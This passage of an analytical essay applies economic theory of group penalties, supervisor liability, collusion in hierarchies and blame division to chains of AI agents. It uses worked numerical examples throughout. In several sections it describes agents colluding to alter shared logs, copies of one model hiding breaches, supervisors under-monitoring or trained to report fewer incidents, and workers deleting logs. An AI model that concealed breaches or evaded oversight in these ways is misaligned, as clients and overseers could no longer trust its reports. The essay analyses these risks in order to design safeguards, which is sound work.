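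All this depends on the agents having separate owners. If one firm ran all four agents, it would lose 120 each time, and the group penalty would be a large individual penalty on the firm.

### Catching the culprit or sparing the innocent

The example has a fixed group and a fixed maximum penalty. *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) examines more generally when an authority should punish a whole group that contains one unknown offender. The authority can investigate and fine one suspect, who may be the wrong person, or it can fine everyone. Fining everyone guarantees that the offender pays and saves the cost of investigating, but it also punishes every innocent member.

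Miceli and Segerson find that the choice between punishing a group and punishing an individual depends on the purpose of the punishment. If the purpose is deterrence, the authority can fine one member chosen by lot and multiply the fine by the size of the group. A fine of 56 on one of four companies, chosen by lot, gives each the same expected loss as a fine of 14 on each of them. An investigation that the authority chooses to pay for works better than a lottery, so individual punishment is better for this purpose.

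If the purpose is to give the offender a fitting punishment after the event, the ranking can reverse. Let B be the benefit of fining the offender an amount F, let n be the number of members, and let σ be the social cost of each unit of fine on an innocent person. A group fine is worth

B − (n − 1)σF.

A lottery punishes the offender with probability 1/n and an innocent member otherwise, so it is worth 1/n as much as fining the whole group. With B = 100, F = 14, n = 4 and σ = 1, the group fine is worth 58 and the lottery 14.5. If punishing one random member is worthwhile, punishing all of them is more so, though a good enough investigation can be worth more than either.

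Miceli and Segerson's conclusion about deterrence depends on being able to raise the individual fine. In the worked example, an individual penalty would have to exceed 50 to deter when the client traces only 20% of breaches, but the maximum is 30. Dillbary and Miceli include such a limit in their model and let the authority choose how many people to punish. In their example, one of 200 protesters breaks a shop window, causing 500 dollars of damage. The authority could fine all of them 500 dollars, fifty of them 2,000 dollars, or one of them 100,000 dollars. If it chooses whom to fine at random, each protester's expected loss is 500 dollars in every case. If nobody can pay more than 2,000 dollars, the authority has to fine at least fifty people to keep the same deterrence.

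By this reasoning, the client in the worked example does not need to penalise all four companies. If it drew two at random and took 30 from each, the worker agent's company would face an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12, which is still enough to deter the breach.

Dillbary and Miceli want to explain why enforcers find group punishment attractive, not to recommend it. Part of their explanation is that enforcers ignore the people it wrongly hurts. If a fine costs nothing to impose and harm to innocents does not count, the best policy in their model is to spend nothing on finding the culprit. An operator that can restrict every agent with one setting might likewise see little reason to improve its logs.

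Once the model includes harm to innocents, the best policy either punishes one person or uses the maximum sanction. A mild penalty on many people is never best, because the authority can drop the least likely suspects, penalise the rest more heavily and spend less on investigation without losing deterrence. This seems to count against group probation for the peers, but the model assumes that one penalty of 30 is no worse than three of 10, which is doubtful if a penalty of 30 would close a small company. The model also omits, by design, the information that group members might provide, which is the main benefit in Levinson's argument.

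Penalties paid as compensation have another limit. Dillbary and Miceli note that civil liability generally cannot exceed the total harm, so each additional group member reduces everyone's share. If the damage in the worked example came to 40, each company would owe 10 and expect to pay 8, so the worker agent's company would still gain by skipping the check.

A group penalty might instead get the culprit to confess. Miceli describes a proposal by the legal scholar Saul Levmore, prompted by a case in which a patient was injured during an operation and none of the medical staff would say who was at fault. If the harm is 500, a court could threaten each of them with a penalty of 600 unless someone admits responsibility. The culprit would then save 100 by confessing, but may guess that no court would really take 600 from every innocent person. Innocent members also have a reason to name someone,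 but Miceli and Segerson point out that they need not name the right person. A peer's accusation against the worker agent would therefore need support from records the peer could not have altered.

### Enforcement, free-riding and revolt

Levinson's argument depends on the peers responding to the breach. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn examines when they would in *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms* (1988), which models groups in which one member's violation brings a penalty on everyone. It may be rational for members to make one another comply, to do nothing, or to revolt against the authority, depending on the group's size and cohesion, among other things.

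Peer enforcement is most stable when the authority's penalty is heavy, policing is cheap and members have real influence over one another. Small groups tend to police themselves best, although in Heckathorn's equations the ideal size increases as detection becomes less likely. In the worked example, a peer that knows the worker agent is about to skip a check expects its own company to lose 24. A warning that costs 4 and is certain to stop the breach would leave that company 20 better off.

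Each peer would still prefer that another peer spend the 4. If all three wait, nobody sends the warning. This free-riding on enforcement is more likely when policing is expensive, when members have little effect on one another, or when the group is so large that each member can reasonably expect someone else to act. An operator could reduce it by giving one named peer the job of checking each plan.

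Members can also enforce a rule that they break themselves. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, finds that cooperation in enforcing a rule can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following it. A peer might report the worker agent's skipped checks but still skip its own, because it gains from the others' compliance and keeps the 10 from its own breach. Heckathorn thinks such hypocrisy may help groups start and sustain cooperation. If enough members police the others, they can end up policing everyone, including the hypocrites.

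Joint resistance is rational when the group is cohesive and resisting costs its members less than complying. Members can then use the influence they have over each other to enforce silence instead of the rule. Suppose four companies could each save 10 by skipping checks. By altering their shared logs at a cost of 3 each, they could reduce the chance that the client notices any damage from 80% to 20%. If they all broke the rule, each would expect to gain 10 − 6 − 3 = 1, where 6 is the expected penalty. A company that refused to alter its logs would endanger the others, so they would have a reason to exclude it.

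A penalty of 40 would make this plan unprofitable, since each company would expect to lose 8 in penalties and 3 in concealment costs. But it would also increase the gain from better concealment. The authority would do better to keep its own copy of the logs, so that the companies could not hide the damage by agreement. Supervisors who pay for their subordinates' failures can have a similar motive to conceal them.

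### The objection from desert

A group penalty may be wrong even if it prevents breaches. A fourth peer might have seen no warning sign and had no access to the worker agent's plan, yet its company would lose 30 along with the others. The objection from desert is that nobody should be penalised without having done something to deserve it, however useful the penalty is to others.

The political philosopher Avia Pasternak identifies two problems with collective punishment: whether a group is the sort of moral agent that can be responsible for a wrong, and whether membership can justify placing a burden on an individual. Levinson's argument does not solve the second problem, because Levinson does not claim that the members deserve the penalty. The same reasoning would allow an authority to fine a suspect's grandmother if she were the person best able to control him.

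Penalising a whole group of agents can be unfair to their operators even if an AI agent cannot deserve anything, because a lost deposit or a month of reduced capacity costs an operator money. That operator may be the owner of a small company whose agent happened to share a workspace with a careless one.

One reply is that members consented when they joined. The Grameen borrowers chose their partners and knew they would have to cover one another's debts. A company could likewise agree to share liability before deploying its agent alongside others. Its consent means more if it knows who the other members are, can refuse newcomers and can leave without losing most of its business. It means little if the company must accept shared liability to use the only marketplace for its services. An agent's acceptance would not show consent, because its operator could instruct it to accept.

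Another reply is that the penalised members could have prevented the harm. Miceli observes that modern group penalties usually fall on people whom others see as partly to blame. In the operating-room case, those who stayed silent were protecting the guilty person, which many people would consider wrong in itself. The peer that saw the unusually long list of records can be criticised in a similar way if it could recognise the danger and had a way to report it, but the fourth peer cannot. This reply therefore justifies penalising only members who failed to do something they should have done, and a sanction limited to them is no longer really collective.

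A month of extra monitoring is easier to justify than permanent removal because it is mild and reversible. But Dillbary and Miceli warn that enforcers treat small burdens as if they were no burden at all. They cite police checkpoints and brief stops, which courts have allowed because each delay is short, even though almost everyone delayed is innocent. An operator that extends its agents' probation every time something goes wrong could make the same mistake.

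A milder group penalty also deters less. If group probation costs each company 5, the worker agent's company expects to lose 0.8 × 5 = 4 and will still skip the check to save 10. But probation might encourage reporting. If it begins only when the client notices damage and cannot find the culprit, a peer with evidence would report whenever doing so cost less than 5. If these reports let the client trace 40% of breaches, a penalty of 30 on the culprit would deter the worker agent. This seems the most defensible use of a group sanction, because the heavy penalty falls on the party that broke the rule. Probation still burdens the fourth peer, which has nothing to report, so the operator should exempt any agent that could not have seen the problem.

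### When the members are copies of one model

None of the models above covers a group whose members are copies of one another. The argument for treating copies differently extends the theory, and its figures are also illustrative.

Because agents on one model tend to share its faults, a breach by one is evidence about the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared model has a flaw that makes it delete the wrong records in 20% of clean-up tasks. Without the flaw, it does so in 1% of them. Before anything goes wrong, the chance of a bad deletion in the next task is

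0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, or 2.9%.

After one copy makes a bad deletion, the chance that the model has the flaw rises to 0.02 / 0.029, or about 69%. The chance that another copy will make a bad deletion in its next clean-up task rises to about 14%, nearly five times what it was. This gives the operator a good reason to monitor every copy, even if it thinks none of them deserves a penalty. The extra monitoring is like recalling a car model after one car's brakes fail.

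Unlike a punishment, monitoring on these grounds makes sense only if the fault is in the shared model. If the worker agent deleted the records because of its own badly written search rule, the deletion is weak evidence about peers with different instructions. The monitoring should also end when the evidence changes, whereas a fixed month of group probation would continue regardless. The operator could give the other copies twenty clean-up tasks on a test database. If they made no bad deletions, the chance that the model had the flaw would fall from 69% to about 3%, and there would be little reason to keep monitoring them.

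The same reasoning applies to copies owned by different companies. If one company's agent makes a bad deletion, every other user of that model has reason to test its own agent, even if the companies have never dealt with each other, but the deletion does not justify fining those users.

Copies of an agent are less promising as monitors. Suppose an agent misses 30% of the dangerous plans it reviews. Three reviewers that made independent mistakes would all miss the same plan only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Three copies with identical blind spots would all miss it 30% of the time, so the second and third reviews would add nothing. Real copies probably fall in between, since they may have different instructions and see different information. A group penalty cannot make an agent report a danger it does not recognise, however much its operator stands to lose.

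Copies of the same model might also find it easier to resist, because agents that reason alike may reach the same plan for hiding a breach without discussing it. That would remove much of the difficulty of organising Heckathorn's revolt. An operator that wants peers to watch the worker agent should therefore run at least one peer on a different model, give it separate access to the logs and test whether it catches mistakes that the others miss.

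## Economic theory of penalising supervisors

Economists who study liability generally want it to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In a supervisory chain, that is often someone above the worker agent, because a supervisor can usually stop a bad plan rather than just warn about it, as a peer can.

Suppose one company runs the worker agent and a second company, the supervisor, runs the supervising agent. The supervisor can spend 2 to test each search rule on a copy of the database, which cuts the chance of a mass deletion from 5% to 1%. A deletion would cost the client 100, so the test prevents an expected loss of 4. The supervisor gains by running the test if it has to pay the 100 when records disappear, but saves 2 by skipping it if it pays nothing. If the worker agent's company could run the same test for 1, it would be the better party to hold liable, provided it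 could pay the 100.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give three reasons to hold a company liable for its employees' wrongdoing instead of penalising only the employees. Employees often cannot pay for the harm, the company can often identify and discipline a wrongdoer more cheaply than the state can, and some employees do not respond rationally to penalties. The case for penalising the supervisor is stronger still when the workers are AI agents, because they have no money.

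### When a supervisor prefers not to look

Monitoring prevents some breaches but exposes others that would have stayed hidden. If a supervisor is penalised for every breach that anyone discovers, monitoring can therefore increase its total penalties. This is the perverse effect that Arlen (1994) describes in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman build on it.

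Suppose the supervisor pays 100 for each discovered breach. Without monitoring there are 10 breaches a year and the client discovers 20% of them, so the supervisor expects to lose

10 × 0.2 × 100 = 200.

With monitoring there are only 6 breaches, but 60% of them come to light, and the expected loss is

6 × 0.6 × 100 = 360.

The supervisor prefers not to monitor, even if monitoring is free. Monitoring prevents four breaches, which would save the supervisor 80 if the discovery rate stayed at 20%, but it also raises that rate, which adds 240. Raising the penalty does not help, because both expected losses grow in the same proportion. At 1,000 per breach, the supervisor would expect to lose 2,000 without monitoring and 3,600 with it.

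Monitoring makes misconduct more likely to be discovered because it leaves evidence. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but investigators can demand them. In the case of one such firm, Princeton Newport, the US government used the firm's own trading records and taped calls. A client's lawyers could use a supervising agent's review notes in the same way.

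If the penalty drops to 30 for a supervisor that monitored and reported what it found, its expected loss is 6 × 0.6 × 30 = 108 with monitoring and 200 without, so it would spend up to 92 on monitoring. The harm can also justify a penalty of 30. If each breach costs the client 18 and the discovery rate is 60%, the supervisor pays 18 per breach on average. This follows Arlen and Kraakman's general rule of dividing the harm by the probability of discovery.

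Even with the reduced penalty, the supervisor may not report a breach. Once the supervisor has found a breach, it is too late to prevent it, and reporting brings a guaranteed penalty of 30. If the client has a 20% chance of finding out anyway, the expected penalty for silence is only 0.2 × 100 = 20. The two would be equal if the penalty for concealment rose to 150, or if the client raised its own chance of finding out to 30%, for example by keeping a separate copy of the logs.

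A check that stops a bad plan before it runs avoids the difficulty because it leaves no breach to discover. Arlen and Kraakman find that making the supervisor pay for all harm works well for preventive measures of this kind but badly for audits, investigations and reports. The supervisor in the example would therefore have good reason to test search rules in advance and to avoid reviewing last month's deletions.

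### When someone pays for silence

The company whose agent caused the breach may also pay the supervisor to keep quiet. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal version 1986) sets out the standard model of this problem. The model has three levels: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees more of the agent's work than the principal can.

In Tirole's illustration, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who otherwise sees only that a delivery has arrived. If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret deals, the principal can learn the truth cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer nothing to gain by lying. The principal can then base the worker's pay on the report. If secret deals are possible, an engineer on a fixed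 wage will accept almost any payment for a clean report. In this extreme case, the engineer is of no use to the principal, whatever the principal offers.

If the worker agent's company would lose 50 when the supervisor reported a breach, it would pay the supervisor up to 50 to stay silent. The client therefore has to make an honest report worth more than 50 to the supervisor, and a reward of 51 for each proven breach would be enough. If one task in ten involves a breach, the rewards cost the client about 5 per task. A harsher penalty on the worker agent's company increases the reward the client must offer, because a company facing a loss of 200 can offer the supervisor up to 200.

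The client could instead penalise concealment. If a hidden breach has a 20% chance of being discovered and the penalty for hiding it is S, accepting the 50 is worth 50 − 0.2S to the supervisor, so S has to exceed 250 to make silence unprofitable. If an honest report also costs the supervisor 30, S has to exceed 400, because each unit charged for an honest report raises the required penalty by five units.

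Rewards have a different weakness, because a supervisor that earns 51 per breach has a reason to invent or provoke breaches. Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies might provoke breaches if the state pays them to report their own employees. The client should pay only for evidence that the supervisor could not have manufactured.

Secret deals do less damage when the principal has another way to judge quality. For example, the client could check a random sample of records a week later and tie the supervisor's fee to their condition. Tirole also finds that collusion causes no loss if the supervisor bears all the gains and losses and is risk-neutral. An operator that accepts full liability at a firebreak, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, is close to this position as long as it can cover the losses.

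Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be favours rather than cash. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. Two companies that run agents might approve each other's work quickly or give each other good ratings. Long relationships make such exchanges easier to sustain. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. A client could likewise assign supervising agents to tasks at random.

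The agent and supervisor may also make a deal before any breach. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent that pays the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether. This leaves no false report to find, so a client that wants to catch such a deal has to verify that the supervisor carried out its checks.

### Longer chains

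In the four-company chain from A to D, a report that D has deleted the records must pass through C, B and A to reach the client, and any of them can stop it. If each passes on 90% of the reports it receives, the client hears of about 73% of breaches (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Some of that loss may be unintentional. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes an early model by the economist Oliver Williamson, who drew on psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a line. Information was lost even though each person was satisfied that they had passed on everything important. An AI agent that summarises another agent's summary could lose a warning in the same way, and penalising dishonesty would not prevent this.

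If every supervisor must pay for a breach below it, the bribe that companies would offer to suppress a report grows as the report moves up the chain. D's company would pay C's up to 50 not to report the breach. If C reports it to B, C's company also stands to lose 30 when the client finds out, so C's and D's companies together would pay B's up to 80. If B then reports it to A, B's company stands to lose 30 too, and the three companies would pay A's up to 110. If supervisors that reported promptly owed nothing, the maximum bribe would stay at 50 at every level.

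In a model with different details, Bac (1996) also finds more scope for collusion in the upper part of a hierarchy than in the lower part. Carrillo (2000), in *Corruption in Hierarchies*, shows that stiffer supervision and higher wages can both increase bribery when it can spread upwards and superiors choose how hard to monitor.

Another supervisor added to watch the existing ones would also need watching because, as Mookherjee points out, hired supervisors in general need a reason to put effort into supervision. Sending D's logs straight to the client as well is more promising. If the client spots 60% of breaches in the logs independently of the reports, it learns of 89% in all. A bribe to A would then conceal much less.

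### Strict, duty-based and mixed liability

Under strict liability, the supervisor pays for every discovered breach, however careful it was. Under duty-based liability, it pays nothing if it monitored, reported and corrected as required. Under mixed liability, a careful supervisor pays less than a careless one, but still pays something. The table applies each rule to the example above, with a monitoring cost of 40.

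| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: always 100 per discovered breach | 200 | 360 + 40 = 400 | The supervisor does not look |
| Duty-based: 100, or nothing if it did its duty | 200 | 0 + 40 = 40 | It monitors, but ignores the harm that remains |
| Mixed: 100, or 30 if it did its duty | 200 | 108 + 40 = 148 | It monitors and pays for the harm that remains |

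Whether the supervisor pays for the remaining harm affects how much work it accepts. Suppose a year of database clean-ups is worth 100 to the client, and the client pays the supervisor that full amount. Monitoring costs 40 and the six breaches that still occur cost 6 × 18 = 108, so the work costs more than it is worth. The supervisor would still accept it under duty-based liability, because it would not pay for the breaches and would earn 60. Under mixed liability it would pay for them and lose 48, so it would decline.

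A supervisor might also announce monitoring and not carry it out. If the worker agent's company believes the announcement, breaches still fall to six, and the supervisor expects to lose only 6 × 0.2 × 100 = 120. Bluffing is then cheaper than real monitoring, which costs 148 under the mixed rule, but the worker agent's company will eventually discover the bluff. Raising the penalty for careless supervisors from 100 to 125 increases the expected cost of bluffing to 150, which makes real monitoring the cheaper choice. Arlen and Kraakman note that the higher penalty needs this kind of adjustment when workers cannot see whether they are being monitored.

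They consider mixed liability the best general solution where monitoring is hard to observe, but it requires a court or client to judge whether the supervisor did enough. They suggest asking only whether one more check would have prevented more harm than it cost, which is easier than calculating the ideal amount of monitoring. This may be easier still with software, because a client could give the supervising agent a hundred old plans, some of them dangerous, and count how many of the dangerous ones it catches with and without the extra check.

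Without such a test, a supervisor can get the lower penalty with checks that exist only on paper. *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on US law, observes that courts and agencies typically ask whether a company had compliance structures "ostensibly designed" to detect wrongdoing. An AI agent can produce a thousand plausible review notes in an hour, so the notes are weak evidence that it reviewed anything.

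The client could instead always charge the harm divided by the actual probability of discovery, which does not require anyone to judge the supervisor's diligence. In the example, the charge is 18 / 0.6 = 30 with monitoring and 18 / 0.2 = 90 without. The supervisor's total cost is then 148 if it monitors and 180 if it does not. But it still gains by bluffing, and may still gain by hiding a breach it has found. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend this rule mainly where workers can see the monitoring or the supervisor has a reputation to protect.

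If a supervisor might fail in one duty through no fault of its own, they would split the penalty reduction into one part for monitoring and another for reporting. Otherwise, a supervisor that expects to lose the whole reduction may give up on both duties. A supervisor that monitored properly and found nothing should also get the full reduction, since it had nothing to report.

### How supervisors protect themselves

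A supervisor can also lower its expected penalty in ways that don't help the client, most simply by refusing work. Suppose a task is worth 25 to the client and has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 10, so the task is worth doing. If each of three supervisors must pay the full 1,000, their combined expected penalty is 30. This is more than the task is worth to the client, so the client won't offer a fee high enough for them to accept. If they share a single payment of 1,000, their combined expected penalty falls to 10.

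Refusal can also discourage investment in better agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models online platforms that decide whether to let a user's AI agent operate the user's account. If a platform can exclude agents at will, users and the companies that supply agents invest too little in making them work well. If it must admit every agent, the suppliers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose certification, under which a platform may refuse only agents that fail requirements such as keeping auditable records and stopping when the user withdraws permission. Their simulations of this are illustrative. A supervisor could apply a similar rule to worker agents, and a client could count the supervisor's use of certified agents towards the lower penalty.

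Supervisors can also monitor too much. Monitoring that costs 80 and prevents four breaches of 18 each is wasteful, because it saves only 72. But a supervisor that pays 30 with monitoring and 100 without would save 92 by monitoring, and might do so if it feared that a court would find it careless for doing less. Arlen and Kraakman warn that high penalties and unreliable judgments together produce excessive monitoring.

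The supervisor may save even more by using worker agents that delete their logs after each task. If this cuts the client's chance of discovering a breach from 20% to 5%, the supervisor's expected loss falls from 200 to 50, compared with 148 for honest monitoring under the mixed rule, and the number of breaches stays the same. The client can respond by treating a missing log as a failure to monitor, even if no breach has been discovered. For companies that might be unable to pay after a disaster, Arlen and Kraakman similarly suggest inspecting their monitoring in advance and penalising any gaps then.

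The supervisor may also blame the lowest level. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, explains the development of corporate criminal law as a shifting of risk between companies and the people who work for them. A lower penalty for reporting can encourage supervisors to shift risk onto the agents below them. The supervisor that approved the search rule might report that the worker agent exceeded its instructions, and so receive a penalty of 30 instead of 100. A report should therefore earn the reduction only if it includes the supervisor's own instructions and approvals. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, points out that managers can cause wrongdoing as well as fail to stop it. A supervisor that set an impossible deadline should not escape responsibility by naming the agent that missed it.

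### When the supervisor is an AI agent

A supervising agent has no salary, savings or career, so it cannot lose 200 or 360, but the company that runs it can. Nearly all the calculations above are about companies. Only a company decides whether to accept risky work, what to spend on monitoring and how long to keep logs. In Zhang and Xu's model, too, the company that supplies the agent invests in its capability and safety.

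Training can still give the supervising agent an incentive not to look. Suppose a developer trains it with a negative reward of 100 for every breach discovered under its supervision. In the example, it would score −200 on average by not looking and −360 by looking, so training would favour agents that find less. This would happen even if the agent had no money and no wish to deceive anyone. An operator could produce the same result without training if it tried several models as supervisors and kept the one with the fewest reported incidents. Developers and operators should instead plant known errors in test tasks and score the agent on the share it finds.

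Tirole's model of secret payments applies less directly to AI agents. If one company runs both the supervising agent and the worker agent, the agents don't need a deal, because the company can instruct the supervising agent to report nothing. The client is then dealing with a single party and should not treat the supervising agent's approval as independent evidence. If different companies run the agents, the companies can trade money or favours as Tirole describes, though an agent that keeps no memory between tasks is poorly suited to a long exchange of favours.

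A worker agent can also influence a supervising agent without offering it anything. It might state confidently that last night's backup succeeded when it failed, and the supervising agent might believe it. Rewarding the supervising agent for honest reporting would not correct this error, because it would be reporting what it believes. The remedy is to let the supervising agent check the backup itself.

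Human supervisors have reasons to behave well besides avoiding penalties. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, argue from psychological evidence that people care about others, and that the law can deter them by expressing social condemnation as well as by imposing penalties. Condemnation may not deter a supervising agent. It may affect the people who run the agent, but they can find it easier to blame the software than themselves. Naming one person who answers for each supervising agent's settings would make it harder to blame the software.

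## Dividing responsibility among agents

If a penalty depends on whether a supervisor did its duty, someone must work out what each agent contributed to the harm. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an agent caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the agent's conduct. The test works well when one mistake led to one loss, but less well when several agents failed at once.

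### Three formulas and a harm of 12

Suppose a worker agent writes a bad search rule, a supervising agent approves it, and a monitoring agent ignores the alarm. The resulting mass deletion costs the client 12. Any one of the agents could have prevented it by doing its job, so each is a but-for cause of the entire loss. Charging each agent for the harm it caused would collect 36 for a loss of 12.

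In a second case, two worker agents run the same faulty clean-up at the same moment. Either run alone would have deleted everything, so removing just one agent would not have saved the records. Neither agent is therefore a but-for cause, although together they destroyed the database.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a remedy in 2004. They defined an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the agent's own action to make the difference. In the first case, nothing else has to change, so each agent's degree is 1. In the second, the other agent's run has to change, so each agent's degree is 1/2. Similarly, if a motion passes 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Because these degrees measure how close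 an agent came to making the difference, rather than its share of responsibility, they need not add up to one.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. Each agent's share is the harm its failure adds when the agents fail one after another, averaged over every possible order. In the first case, the three agents can fail in six orders, and the harm appears only when the last agent fails. Each agent comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is 2 × 12 / 6 = 4. In the second case, the first agent to fail adds 12 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so its share is 6.

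| Case | But-for causes | Chockler–Halpern degree | Shapley share of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker agent, supervising agent and monitoring agent must all fail | All three | 1 each | 4 each |
| Either of two worker agents is enough | Neither | 1/2 each | 6 each |
| A bad plan runs if either of two approvers accepts it, and both do | Worker agent only | Worker agent 1, approvers 1/2 each | Worker agent 8, approvers 2 each |

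As the last row shows, designers can unintentionally reduce an approver's share by adding a second approver whose acceptance is also enough. With one approver, the worker agent and the approver would owe 6 each. With two, the first approver would owe only 2, even though it was just as careless.

When a loss occurs only if every overseer fails, Shapley shares also shrink as the chain grows. Adding a fourth agent in the first case lowers each share from 4 to 3. Suppose a check costs 3.5 and all the other agents have failed. In a chain of three, an agent has reason to check because it avoids a charge of 4. In a chain of four, it avoids only 3, so it skips a check that would have prevented a loss of 12. Charging every but-for cause the full 12 would preserve the incentive but collect 48, and someone outside the chain would have to keep the surplus, as in Holmstrom's contract for teams.

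*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) instead divides responsibility by authority. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the fraction of authority that passes to the next agent. An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept, and the last agent keeps everything that reached it. If a principal delegates through three agents and α is 0.8 at every step, the weights are 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. According to Sun's lemma the weights sum to 1, but these sum to 0.8, the first α, because the principal kept the other 0.2.

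Sun also proves that no single agent's weight can exceed 1 − (1 − ᾱ)^k, where ᾱ is the largest delegation degree and k is the number of agents. In this chain the bound is 0.992, which barely constrains the weights. The formula for the weights implies a tighter bound, since no weight can exceed the first α. A more serious problem is that an agent that passes on all its authority has a weight of zero. A supervising agent could therefore escape accountability by giving the worker agent full control and checking nothing. Sun describes experiments but reports no results.

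### What a fair division would have to satisfy

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lists properties that a method of assigning blame should have. It considers agents that share a goal and make a series of decisions. The team's loss is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the average result of its members' actual behaviour.

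One method they examine is marginal contribution, which quantifies the but-for test by measuring an agent's blame as the loss it could have prevented by acting differently while the others acted as they did. They also propose their own method, average participation. For every possible group of agents, it calculates how much of the loss the group could have prevented and divides that amount equally among the members whose participation makes a difference. It then averages each agent's shares over all the groups.

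| Property | Requirement | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame never exceeds the loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals the loss | No | Yes | No |
| Rationality | No group gets more blame than the loss it could have prevented | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | Agents that contribute equally get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
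| Invariance | An agent that makes no difference gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that leaves the team no worse off, with the others unchanged | Yes | No | Only in a weaker form |

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of dividing blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. If a method assigns all the blame, blames equal contributors equally and doesn't blame agents who made no difference, it must sometimes blame an agent more for performing better.

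An invented example shows how this can happen to a careful supervisor. A careless worker agent causes a loss of 12 if the supervising agent checks its work lightly. A thorough check reduces that harm to 4 but adds a loss of 5 from delay, for a total of 9. With a careful worker agent, a light check would lead to no loss and a thorough one to a loss of 5. For two agents, the supervising agent's blame under the Shapley value is the average of what it could save by changing alone and what it could still save once the worker agent had improved. If it checks lightly, those amounts are 3 and 0, so its blame is 1.5. If it checks thoroughly, they are 0 and 5, so its blame is 2.5. Checking thoroughly therefore increases its blame even though it reduces the loss from 12 to 9, because the Shapley value includes what it could have saved with a careful worker agent, which it did not have.

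In a simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent could override another's moves on a grid. The overseer performed best when its beliefs about the other agent were correct, but it received less Shapley blame in some cases where they were wrong.

Average participation avoids much of this problem by leaving some blame unassigned. Suppose either of two agents is enough to cause a loss of 12, so that only both together could have prevented it. The average loss that the three possible groups could have prevented is 4, so each agent is assigned 2 and the other 8 is left unassigned. That may be acceptable for a reputation score, but a client waiting for compensation would receive only 4 of the 12.

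All these calculations become harder when the investigator has to estimate how the agents behave. In the simulations, treating a best guess as fact typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. As a safeguard, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. The safeguard is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. It prevents agents from being blamed because of gaps in the records, but the total blame falls as the gaps widen, so a separate penalty for missing logs is needed.

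### Agents that could each have prevented the harm

One agent's blame for a harm need not reduce another's. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count the agents that could have prevented a harm and hold each of them responsible. An agent is responsible if, at some point before the harm, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

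Mohsen and Naumov's example has three lakes and three factories. Factory 1 can dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in A or C. Two loads in one lake kill the fish. If the factories choose in turn, and the first two pick A and B, factory 3 can save all the fish by choosing C, and is responsible if it chooses A. But if the first two pick A and C, factory 3 will kill fish whatever it does, and nobody is responsible under the definition. Factory 2 made the harm unavoidable, but choosing B would not have guaranteed a good outcome, since factory 3 might still have chosen A. They call this a responsibility gap. Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company closes the gap, because that company can always coordinate the two loads to save the fish.

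A system has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every possible harm. With six factories, and a rule that four loads kill the fish in a lake, two agents running three factories each are enough for two-oversight. Either agent can send one load to each lake, and the other can then add at most two loads to any of them, so if the fish die, both agents could have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that whenever some way of distributing the decisions achieves k-oversight, a distribution among k agents achieves it too. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding such a distribution.

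The firm with the deleted records could apply this most simply by requiring both the supervising agent and one peer to approve any mass deletion, which gives each a veto. Adding a veto-holder here makes one more agent accountable for the whole harm, whereas under the Shapley value it reduces each agent's share.

Under this definition, a peer that can only send a warning is not responsible, because the supervising agent might ignore the warning. On this view, putting the three original peers on group probation makes sense only if the firm first gives them the power to stop a deletion. The firm would also have to show them the worker agent's plan, because Mohsen and Naumov's agents know which decisions the others have already made.

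### The Accountability Horizon

Some chains may be impossible to divide fairly at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

- **Attributability:** only agents whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** no agent's share exceeds the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
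- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to one.

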